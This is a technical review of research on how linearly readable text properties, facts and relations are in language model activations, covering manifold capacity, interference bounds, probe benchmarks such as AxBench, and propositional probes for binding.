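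Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, applied the measure to language models. They studied BERT, an early model trained to fill in blanked-out words, and several related models. Their categories included 80 common words, 33 parts of speech and 61 kinds of meaning, each with 50 examples. The 80 words gave 4,000 points in BERT's 768 dimensions. That is well over twice as many points as dimensions, so almost no assignment would have been separable if the points had been unstructured.

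At blanked-out positions, capacity rose through the layers for words, parts of speech, kinds of meaning and named entities, but fell for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Where the word was visible, capacity started high and then fell, most steeply for the words themselves. In models with random weights, capacity stayed close to the minimum from Cover's count. Mamou and colleagues plot capacity relative to the first layer, so the curves show whether it rose or fell, but not what share of assignments a probe could separate in the full activations.

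Later work found that capacity also depends on what comes before the text. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 sentences written by a language model, each labelled with one of five emotions, one of five topics and one of five intentions. Placing a few labelled example sentences before the test sentence raised the capacity for all three sets of categories in the middle layers, even when the examples were for a different set. But at the last token in the final layers, examples for one set lowered the capacity for the others. A prompt about topics might therefore make emotions harder to read there, so anyone reporting a coverage figure should say what prompt, if any, preceded the texts.

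Linear probes can also read a property accurately when its capacity is low. Chun and colleagues had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate nested true-or-false expressions in writing, one step at a time. The capacity for each intermediate result peaked just before the model wrote that result, then fell almost to the random baseline, and rose again when a later step needed the result. Linear probes could still read the result with over 90% accuracy during the two steps after the model wrote it.

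Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has kept the information, and high capacity as a sign that the information is ready for use. A simpler part of the explanation is that capacity measures how few randomly chosen dimensions would be enough for a linear readout, whereas a probe can use all of them. A probe can therefore still read a predicate linearly when capacity is low.

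### Interference between features

Cover's count takes the positions of the activations as given. Garg and colleagues instead let the positions vary and ask how many dimensions are needed to store m features so that a linear probe can read every one of them. They start from the claim about sums, which they call linear representation and write as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

with strengths zᵢ between −1 and 1 and directions aᵢ. Linear accessibility is the further requirement that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is within some tolerance ε of zᵢ. Substituting the sum into the probe's score gives

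bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

The first part is the signal, and the rest is interference. Every other active feature adds interference equal to its strength times its overlap with the probe, bᵢ·aⱼ.

Suppose the probe for "is a question" has an overlap of 1 with its own feature, 0.2 with "mentions a dog", 0.25 with "is in French", 0.2 with "mentions a lawsuit" and −0.4 with "is about cooking". Active features have strength 1.

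| Active features | Is it a question? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| question | yes | 1.00 |
| question, cooking | yes | 0.60 |
| dog, French | no | 0.45 |
| dog, French, lawsuit | no | 0.65 |

If no text has more than two active features, questions score at least 0.60 and other texts at most 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 works. Once texts can have three, no threshold works, because a French text about a dog and a lawsuit outscores a question about cooking. No single overlap between features is large enough to cause this error, but the overlaps add up.

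With only five features, a probe can avoid the problem by being at right angles to the other four directions. This is possible for every feature as long as the features' directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and its effect depends on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues assume sparsity, which means that at most k of the m features are active in any text.

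If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the total interference is smaller than ε. Random directions can achieve this. Give each feature a vector whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin toss, and use the same vector as its probe. Two such vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d, so pushing the overlaps below ε/k takes a number of dimensions proportional to k². Keeping every one of the roughly m²/2 pairs below this limit adds a factor of log m. Garg and colleagues' calculation gives

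d ≈ 4k² ln(m)/ε².

For yes-or-no features, a tolerance of ½ is enough, because a threshold of ½ then classifies every text correctly. The formula becomes 16k² ln m, which gives about 3,500 dimensions for a million features with at most four active at once. Increasing the number of features to a trillion only doubles this, but allowing eight active features instead of four quadruples it to about 14,000. An activation with 4,096 entries can therefore represent far more features than it has entries, though this construction guarantees perfect reading of a million features only when at most four are active.

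Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better, since d must always be at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k). They arrange the overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ in an m × m table. Because the vectors have d entries, the table has rank at most d, meaning that every row is a combination of the same d or fewer rows. Noga Alon had earlier proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have high rank.

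If d is too small, any group of about m/(4k) features contains a pair whose overlap exceeds ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, shows that such pairs are common enough for some probe to have overlaps this large with at least 2k features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. In a text with just those k features, the overlaps add up to more than ε, so the probe fails. A similar argument covers yes-or-no features with a separate threshold for each.

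The limit is much less strict for nonlinear methods. If k of m features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover all their strengths exactly. The method is to find the combination of features that adds up to the activation with the smallest total absolute strength. With a million features and 100 active, k log(m/k) is about 900, while k² log m is about 138,000. Both figures leave out constants, so only the gap between them is informative. A linear probe can therefore fail because too many features share the space, even when the activation determines every feature's strength.

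### How much the theorems leave open

These results are for probes that are correct on every combination of k features, whereas coverage only requires a good score on typical texts. Suppose the directions are random, as in the construction above, and each text has k other active features, independent of the one being read. The overlaps then have random signs and largely cancel out, so the interference has an average near zero and a standard deviation of √(k/d). This makes the AUROC approximately Φ(√(d/2k)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 entries, the AUROC is practically 1 for 100 active features and 0.92 for 1,000, and it stays above 0.90 up to about 1,250.

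The guarantee of perfect reading held only up to four active features, so the number of readable properties depends heavily on the standard used. Features in real texts are not independent, which could reduce or increase the interference. If French texts in a collection often mention lawsuits, the overlaps of the French and lawsuit features with the question probe may add up more often than they would by chance. A fitted probe can partly correct for such patterns, but the correction may fail on texts from another source.

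Garg and colleagues assume sparsity on the grounds that any one text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts. This is plausible but doesn't give a value for k. Sparse autoencoders produce short lists of active features, but they are trained to keep those lists short, so the length isn't an independent measurement of sparsity.

Many predicates are not sparse either. "Is in English", "contains no numbers" and "is shorter than 500 words" are all true of many texts. Some of these need no feature of their own, because reversing the signs of a probe for "contains numbers" gives a probe for "contains no numbers". Predicates about length can share one direction and differ only in the threshold.

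For the same reason, the number of readable predicates could be far larger than m. If interference is small, a probe can detect "is a French question" by adding the scores for "is in French" and "is a question" and setting the threshold at 1.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives a probe for "is in French or is a question".

The theorems also assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and Garg and colleagues leave open how many features a linear probe could read from activations built differently. Even if the assumption holds, their upper bound shows only that a suitable arrangement exists, and training might not produce it. Training rewards predicting text, and the next layer reads only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, so a property that doesn't help with prediction may have no usable direction even when there is room for one.

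## What happens when hundreds of properties are tested?

Two studies from 2025 each tested more than a hundred properties with linear probes. The larger one, AxBench, reports only averages, with a mean AUROC of 0.94 for its best linear methods. The other gives enough individual scores to calculate a fraction. Its probes reached 0.90 on 35 of 46 datasets, or 76%. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the properties and where they got the texts.

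### 500 concepts at each of four sites

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and for steering its output towards them. They read activations from two layers in each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of these four layers, they drew 500 concepts from descriptions of SAE features. About two thirds of the concepts concern ordinary text, a quarter code and the rest mathematics.

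For each concept, GPT-4o mini answered 72 training instructions and worked the concept into every answer. The 72 negatives were Gemma's answers to other instructions, and the same negatives were reused for every concept to save money. The test texts followed the same pattern, with a few hard negatives added. To make these, GPT-4o mini listed words related to the concept, picked those with a second, unrelated meaning, and wrote answers that used the second meaning.

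Wu and colleagues trained the probes on individual tokens and labelled every token in a positive answer as positive, even if the concept appeared in only a few words. They then combined the token scores into one score per answer, though they describe taking the maximum in one part of the paper and the mean in another. The table gives the mean AUROC over 500 concepts at the lowest- and highest-scoring sites, and the average across all four sites.

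| Method | Lowest site | Highest site | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.869 | 0.966 | 0.938 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen on training texts | 0.907 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with that description | 0.631 | 0.755 | 0.695 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. The differences between the top three methods are not statistically significant. "Prompting" means asking a language model to rate the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2. It scored slightly lower than the linear methods, but such a coarse scale produces many ties, each of which counts as only half a win.

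Limited training data probably did not lower the scores much. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of training texts from 6 to 144 for ten of the concepts, ReFT-r1's scores eventually levelled off.

All the figures in the table are averages. By the formula given earlier, a mean of 0.942 guarantees coverage of at least 71% at a threshold of 0.80 and 42% at 0.90. Wu and colleagues plot a curve of hits against false alarms for every concept, but they don't list the scores. Their release for about 16,000 concepts per model contains only training texts, not test results. The data for the 500 concepts are public, so anyone could refit the probes and find the fraction of concepts that reach each threshold.

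### How much of the score comes from the concept?

The word-count classifier misorders 8.6% of positive–negative pairs, and the difference of means misorders 5.8%. Using the activations therefore removes about a third of the errors, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than readers might infer from the AUC of 0.942.

The gap is small partly because the SAE descriptions tend to be about single tokens. A concept such as "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts" can be recognized from the words in the text. A random sample of describable properties would not have this bias, and it would not start from directions that a linear method had already found.

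The texts also differ in formatting. Gemma's sample answers in the paper are full of asterisks, which mark bold type and bullet points, whereas the prompt for GPT-4o mini asked for plain text. Counting asterisks could therefore separate many positives from ordinary negatives, whatever the concept. It would not separate positives from hard negatives, because GPT-4o mini wrote both, but hard negatives make up only about a tenth of the negatives.

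Genre may be another clue. The positives for a code concept are all answers to coding instructions, while Wu and colleagues describe the negatives as 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. If the test negatives follow this mix, a probe that recognised only code would score the positives above 85% of the ordinary negatives and equal to the rest, giving an AUROC of 0.925 on every code concept.

Some errors lower the scores instead. The labels record whether GPT-4o mini was told to include the concept, and Wu and colleagues describe no check on whether the description is also true of the negatives. One description, "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", fits almost any answer. A probe that detected this property perfectly would find it in positives and negatives alike and score about 0.5, so a probe that scores 0.95 must be detecting something else.

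An experiment in the appendix gives another reason for caution. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the large concept set to turn a written description into a direction, then tested it on 500 concepts it had not seen. With no labelled texts for the new concepts, its directions averaged 0.945 on the smaller model and 0.965 on the larger one, compared with 0.965 and 0.966 for directions fitted to labelled texts.

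The fine-tuned model may have learned a general rule that connects meanings to directions. If so, one could build a probe for a new predicate just by writing the predicate down. But the generated directions may instead mostly separate GPT-4o mini's writing from Gemma's, which would give them high scores on any concept. Scoring them on hard negatives alone would help distinguish these explanations.

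### When only one text in a hundred is positive

A detector's practical value depends on how common the positives are, but AUROC does not reflect this. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 3,600 more negatives per concept, which made about 1% of the texts positive. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that the detector flags).

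In an invented example, a probe has an AUROC of 0.942, and its scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width. With 36 positives and 36 negatives, the threshold that maximizes F1 flags 32 positives and 6 negatives, for an F1 of about 0.87. With 3,636 negatives, the same threshold would flag nearly 580 of them. The best threshold is then much higher, and the same probe flags only 14 of the 36 positives, along with 23 negatives, for an F1 just under 0.4.

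Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods changed little when positives became rare. SAE features did badly in both settings, although one might expect features that are usually inactive to produce few false positives. For each method, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1. If they chose it on the test texts, as their description suggests, detectors would do somewhat worse on new texts. A coverage figure based on AUROC therefore counts the predicates for which a probe ranks texts well, which may be far more than it could detect reliably in a large collection.

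### Single SAE features as detectors

Every concept on the list started as a description of an SAE feature, yet using that feature to detect the concept gives the lowest average score in the table, 0.695. Wu and colleagues also searched the whole dictionary for the feature with the highest AUROC on the training texts for each concept, and these features averaged 0.917. So for many concepts, the SAE had a feature that separated the texts well, but it was not the one with the matching description.

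This suggests that many of the descriptions were poor, and Wu and colleagues agree that bad labels explain at least part of the result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled SAE features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these labelled features scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on AxBench. This result concerns steering, so it is only indirect evidence that bad labels help explain the detection result. The search through the dictionary may also have inflated the SAEs' results, because with 16,000 or more candidates it could easily find a feature that responded to formatting or genre.

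Poor descriptions can't be the whole explanation. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made artificial activations by adding up known directions, so every feature is linear by construction and needs no description. It used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Logistic regression still reached an F1 of about 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for SAE features, even though each SAE feature was scored against the true feature it matched best. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) suggests that one cause may be the penalty that keeps SAE features sparse, which may spread the evidence for a concept over more tokens when a few strong activations would be easier to detect.

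Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs a better chance by fitting probes to 16 or 128 features together. The probes still did no better on average than logistic regression on the raw activations, whether training data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or deliberately mislabelled. In a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say SAEs at first seemed to do better on some noisy datasets. The advantage disappeared when they picked the best method by its score on validation texts instead of its test score.

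Some single features are nevertheless excellent detectors within one dataset. In the 113-dataset study, one feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. So a low score for an SAE feature is weak evidence against linear readability, and a feature that scores high may detect a narrower property than its description suggests.

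### A fraction from existing datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets cover a much wider range than AxBench, including whether a headline is about China, whether a message is spam, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a snippet of code is written in Python, and whether one sentence implies another. People wrote most of the texts. Each test set has at least 100 texts, and the average is 1,945. For a set of average size, an AUROC near 0.90 has a standard error below 0.01, compared with about 0.04 in AxBench.

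The researchers trained five kinds of probe on up to 1,024 examples: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They tried ten settings of each, and logistic regression, the simplest of the five, most often had the highest test score. The researchers repeated the main comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, where SAE probes again did not beat the other methods.

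The paper's main results are averages, but a table in one appendix lists the scores of logistic regression on the last token of Gemma-2-9B for a random selection of datasets. The caption gives the number of datasets as 60, but the table has 46 rows. The paper's win rates for the same experiment, 2.2%, 8.7% and 19.6%, equal 1, 4 and 9 out of 46, so 46 is probably the right number. Counting the scores above any threshold gives the fraction of datasets that pass it.

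| AUROC threshold | All 46 datasets | Without nine easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 39 (85%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| 0.90 | 35 (76%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| 0.95 | 32 (70%) | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| 0.99 | 21 (46%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |

These are true fractions of a list that a few researchers happened to collect. If the 46 are a random sample of the 113, coverage of the full list at 0.90 is probably between 66% and 86%. That range does not apply to describable properties in general.

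The last column leaves out two groups of datasets. In 21 of the 113 datasets, the label depends only on whether the text contains a fixed phrase, such as "credit card" or "human rights". Seven of these are among the 46, and they all score at least 0.998. Two more datasets concern news topics, but a single SAE feature that tracks text length separates their classes with an AUROC of about 0.99, so a probe can succeed without detecting the topic. Removing only successes necessarily lowers the fraction, and some of the remaining datasets may be too hard for equally accidental reasons. The column shows how much a few choices about which datasets to include can change the result.

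The mean of the 46 scores is 0.934, close to the AxBench average, but the median is 0.98 because most datasets have nearly perfect scores and a minority do badly. The mean alone guarantees only that at least 34% of the datasets reach 0.90, which is less than half the actual figure. AxBench's coverage is probably also well above its guaranteed 42%, unless its scores are spread very differently.

### Which datasets fall short, and why

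Eleven datasets score below 0.90. Four of them lie between 0.83 and 0.89:

- whether a practical answer about the physical world is correct
- whether an action is morally acceptable
- whether two sentences are paraphrases
- whether one sentence neither implies nor contradicts another

The other seven score between 0.62 and 0.79. Five are happiness in tweets, sadness in tweets, hate speech, the truth of common-sense statements, and whether an abstract is about digestive diseases. The remaining two depend on facts about the world, namely whether a historical figure was a politician and whether a place in New York is in Manhattan.

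Reading only the last token explains part of the shortfall. Kantamneni and colleagues also fitted a probe that learns which tokens to give weight to. It raised the score for Manhattan from 0.78 to 0.87 and for hate speech from 0.72 to 0.81. With this probe, 42 of the 46 datasets reach 0.80, up from 39, but only one more reaches 0.90. The learned weighting makes the procedure nonlinear, so these gains don't strictly count towards linear coverage, but they do show that the last token lacked information that was available elsewhere in the text.

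The way researchers fit a linear probe can matter even more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a rerun on some of the same datasets, also with Gemma-2-9B. In the rerun, the earlier study's logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.944, meaning it scored at least that high on half of the datasets, while the rerun's own linear probe had a median of only 0.814. A poor result from one linear probe is therefore weak evidence that no linear probe would work. The 0.944 median is also lower than the 0.98 for the 46 datasets above, perhaps because the rerun used a different selection of datasets.

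### Wrong labels

Some of the low scores may come from bad labels. The best evidence is from CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, where 25% of the labels conflicted with the judgements of a panel of three language models. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the problem through a single SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences that activated it were labelled grammatical but clearly weren't. They later found the same kind of error with an ordinary logistic regression probe, which gave "In front of them happen" a 93% chance of being ungrammatical, although the dataset labels it grammatical.

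They then tested their classifiers against the panel's labels. The probe matched the panel about as often as the original labels did. But on sentences where the panel and the dataset disagreed, the SAE feature matched the panel far more often than the probe did, likely because the probe had learned some of the errors in the faulty labels, while the SAE feature was learned without any labels.

The panel also made mistakes, such as rejecting "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct English. The true error rate is therefore probably below 25%, and may be closer to the 13% disagreement that native speakers showed in an earlier check. CoLA is not among the 46 datasets, and nobody has published a similar check for most of those that are. Readers often disagree about emotion and hate speech, so low scores there may be due as much to the labels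 as to the activations.

### An earlier study and a newer one

Thirty of the 113 datasets, including the ones about fixed phrases, come from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), an earlier study that covered about a hundred features. It used sparse probes, which can use only a few of a model's neurons, sometimes just one. This test is harder than the one that defines coverage, because a property that needs small contributions from a thousand neurons would fail it even if an ordinary linear probe could read the property perfectly. The share of features that pass would therefore be a lower limit on the share that are linearly readable.

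*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) tested 175 categories, such as animals, emotions, professions and code constructs, on four models: Gemma 3-4B, Qwen 3.5-4B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral 7B. Each category had 50 hand-picked words, and the negatives were the rest of the model's vocabulary. The method keeps only the sign, plus or minus, of each entry in the activation, finds the entries whose signs are typical of the category, and scores a word by how many of those signs it matches, without fitting any weights.

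The average AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 on all four models. On a related measure, at least one entry scored 0.75 or higher by itself for every category on three of the models, and for 168 of 171 categories on Mistral. Random sets of 50 words rarely scored above 0.65.

These results provide little evidence about predicates of whole texts, because each input was a single word. Each category was also tested on the same words that defined it. The method did about as well on the embeddings, before the model had processed anything, so it may mostly have shown that related words have similar vectors. The method also discards the size of each entry, which a linear probe would use.

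Nalagatla and colleagues' tests on running text are more informative. The average AUROC in these tests fell to between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model. The researchers also tested words with two meanings, only one of which belonged to the category. The word scored higher in the context where it had that meaning in 69% to 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

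## Can facts and relations between things be read linearly?

Two of the low-scoring datasets in the last section were about whether a historical figure was a politician and whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. A probe can read such a fact only if the model adds it to its activations while processing the name. Other texts state the fact, as in "The nurse lives in France", and the model has to keep track of who lives where.

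### One linear map per relation

Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model gets from subject to object by a nearly linear step. Let s be the activation of the subject's last token at some earlier layer. Let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the word after "Miles Davis plays the". Everything the model does in between is a function F, with o = F(s). F passes through many nonlinear layers, but near any one subject s₀ it has the approximation

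F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀).

W is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of o changes per unit change in each entry of s. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and the matching constant b over eight examples of a relation to get one map, βWs + b, for the whole relation. They scaled W by β because W alone underestimates how much o changes, and they set β to 2.25 for their main model, GPT-J.

They then applied the map to new subjects and checked whether its top token matched the model's top prediction. The share of matches is the map's faithfulness. They tested only facts the model got right and compared only the first token of each answer.

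"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" uses a collection of 47 relations and over 10,000 facts. It reports a faithfulness above 60% for 48% of the relations in GPT-J. The result is old, since GPT-J dates from 2021 and the other two models tested, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, are also long out of date. The paper lists GPT-J's scores for 46 relations, so readers can count how many pass at other thresholds.

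| Kind of relation | Example | Relations | Above 0.50 | Above 0.60 | 0.80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | a country's capital | 26 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Commonsense | a fruit's colour | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Linguistic | a verb's past tense | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Stereotypes | an occupation's gender | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| All | | 46 | 31 (67%) | 22 (48%) | 12 (26%) |

Only 27% of the factual relations pass at 0.60, so the other three kinds raise the overall figure a lot. Grammatical relations score especially high, with 0.98 for comparatives and 0.95 for past tenses. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) also found linear maps highly effective for word forms. The lowest-scoring relations are a company's CEO (0.06), a person's father (0.07) and a person's mother (0.14).

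The threshold is much easier to reach for some relations than for others. Four of the six stereotype relations have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.50. The father relation has 968 possible answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model may not be able to encode that many linearly at a single layer.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, for the 28 relations whose subjects have names, and found the same gap. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers.

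They also found faults in the dataset. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the model's answer is "University", the first token of many institutions' names, so a map can match it without identifying the institution. The model also appears to connect some subjects' names with something else. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing.

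### A map can fail where a probe would succeed

Each map contains a linear probe for every possible object. If d is the vector with which the model scores the output token "trumpet", the map's score for "trumpet" is

d·(βWs + b) = β(Wᵀd)·s + d·b,

which is a weighted sum of the entries of s plus a constant. (This leaves out a normalisation step before the output.) For the map to be right about Miles Davis, this score has to beat the scores of some 50,000 other tokens. A probe for "plays the trumpet" only has to rank trumpeters above other people.

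Suppose "trumpet" scores 5 for every trumpeter and 1 for everyone else, while "guitar" scores 6 for everyone. The map's top-scoring answer is always "guitar", which is wrong for every trumpeter, but its trumpet direction still has an AUROC of 1.

The choice of β shows the same thing in the real data. Average faithfulness rose from 0.43 to 0.59 when β was raised from 1 to 2.25. But changing β only multiplies all of a probe's weights by the same positive number, which doesn't change how the probe ranks subjects, so by the formula above the AUROC of every direction in the map stays the same. A probe could therefore probably read the individual predicates of well over 48% of these relations.

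Hernandez and colleagues also had only eight examples per relation, far too few to fit a map with about 17 million weights by ordinary regression. Linear regression on those examples did worse than the Jacobian. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained their maps on much larger sets of facts. They tested three models on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, again keeping only those the model knew. At the best layer, the map's first choice was right for 53% to 55% of new subjects, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. These are averages over facts, so they don't show how many relations would pass a threshold.

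Ravfogel and colleagues also propose an explanation for why linear maps work. They trained a small one-layer model to memorise random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the model had enough dimensions, each subject's vector was close to the sum of its attributes' vectors, one for each relation, and a separate linear map could read each attribute. When it had too few, about 80% of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if it had given Miles Davis's birthplace when asked for his instrument.

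In large models, a relation seems easier to read linearly when the name strongly evokes the answer. Rohweder and colleagues averaged Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a name in the gap, and measured how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to the real question. This ranking used no information about the relation, yet its correlation with faithfulness across the 28 relations was 0.74. Countries tend to evoke their capitals, but few people are known for who their father is. If this explanation is right, a list of predicates about what people are famous for would have higher coverage than one about their private lives.

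The approach also extends beyond names. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a linear classifier, given only the activation for a context such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", can reproduce the probabilities the model gives to "past", "present" and "future" when asked about the tense. With yes-or-no questions, this would test predicates in general, although the target would be the model's answer probabilities rather than the true label. Rohweder and colleagues report that the outcome varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

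### Concept directions from inverted maps

A map from subjects to objects can also run backwards. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used this to find a direction for concepts such as "is located in France". They fitted a map Ws + b from cities to countries, took the activations o that the model produced for "France", and computed

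v = average of W†(o − b),

scaled to length 1. W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its 192 strongest dimensions out of 4,096. The weak dimensions have to go because inverting them would magnify their noise. To classify a new city, Chanin and colleagues compared its activation with the direction for each country and chose the country with the largest dot product.

They tested this on 39 of Hernandez and colleagues' relations and compared it with two ordinary ways of finding a direction. One was a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between positive and negative examples. The other averaged the activations for each object.

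| Method | Accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Average activation | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These figures give every relation equal weight. When every test subject counts equally instead, the inverted map's lead over the support vector machine shrinks to about three points on Llama-2-7B. On GPT-J the lead disappears, and each method was significantly better on one of five random splits of the data. The inverted map's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from relations with few examples, where an ordinary probe has little to learn from.

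The inverted map works better there because it learns from the whole relation. With a single training example, its classification accuracy was 0.69 when the example was about a different country, but only 0.31 when it was about the right country. Chanin and colleagues could not explain the lower accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals. Only one city is the capital of France, so there is no second city on which to test the direction. Using many texts that mention Paris would not solve this, because a probe could succeed just by detecting the city's name. Many facts about individuals have this problem, which makes them hard to include in any measurement of coverage.

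They also give two reasons why a probe may fail to find a fact in the subject's activation even when the model answers correctly. First, the model may be guessing. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so its correct answer for a real son is weak evidence that it has stored the fact. Second, the model may retrieve the fact only later, when an attention block writes it into the activation of the token that produces the answer.

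### How often the model has seen the fact

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked in the training data for the cause of the differences between relations. They used two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, because the models' developers had published the training text and copies of the models saved during training. For 24 factual relations, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. They fitted linear maps to eight saved copies of each model, from 41 billion tokens into training to the end. They repeated the analysis on the finished GPT-J, using counts from its own training data.

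They scored the maps by causality instead of faithfulness, which would have been misleading for the early copies of the model because those often predict the same token for every subject. To measure causality, they invert the map, use it to edit the subject's activation, and check whether the model now gives a different object, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

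Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for appearances of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Causality was reliably above 0.9 once this average reached about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held at every stage of training, so the number of appearances mattered more than when they occurred.

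Those thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show that a single fact needs 1,000 mentions. They also don't show that frequency causes linearity, because Merullo and colleagues could not afford to retrain the models on altered data. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation (0.46) with joint appearances in OLMo-3-7B, though they measured faithfulness and used a different kind of correlation.

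A model can also answer correctly about rare facts without a good linear map for them. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map's causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. The stars' names may be part of the problem. In OLMo-3-7B, the star "rho01 Cnc" mainly evoked machining, where CNC stands for computerized numerical control.

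Rare facts could lower coverage considerably, because most people, places and companies appear in few texts. Suppose a probe for "mentions a trumpeter" ranks every text about a well-known trumpeter above all the negatives, but scores texts about obscure trumpeters no differently from negatives. If a share q of the positives are about obscure trumpeters, the AUROC is 1 − q/2, so the predicate passes a threshold of 0.90 only if q is at most a fifth. For the same predicate and model, a dataset of famous musicians would give a perfect score, and one drawn from local newspapers might give 0.6. The newspaper score would be higher if the articles described the person as a trumpeter, because the model could then take the fact from the text.

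### Who lives in France?

When the facts come from the text, a different difficulty arises if the text mentions more than one person. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the example "The CEO and the nurse live in Thailand and France respectively." A probe that detects the country can show that someone in this text lives in France, but showing that it is the nurse also requires binding, the link between each property and the person it belongs to.

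Swapping the two countries would not change which concepts the sentence contains. If the activation were just the sum of the vectors for CEO, nurse, Thailand and France, it would be the same for both sentences, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart.

Language models do distinguish the pairs. According to earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, each such token's activation has one part for its content and another that works like a tag, and tokens that belong together have similar tags. In the example, "CEO" and "Thailand" have one kind of tag, and "nurse" and "France" have another.

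Relations encoded with such tags are hard to read with a fixed direction. Let n be +1 if "nurse" has the first tag and −1 if it has the second, and let f be the same for "France". The nurse lives in France exactly when n and f have the same sign. As with the black discs in Othello, a linear probe can't read this if the pooled activation holds n and f as separate entries. But if the nurse always comes first in the test texts, the probe can read the answer from f alone. Whether "the nurse lives in France" counts as readable could therefore depend on the order of the names in the dataset.

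Feng and colleagues' propositional probes avoid the problem. First, linear probes check each token for names, countries, occupations and foods. Then the method multiplies the tag of each country, occupation or food by the tag of each name, and picks the name that matches best. With 60 names and 20 countries, a separate probe for every pair would need 1,200 directions, while this method needs 80 directions and one rule for comparing tags.

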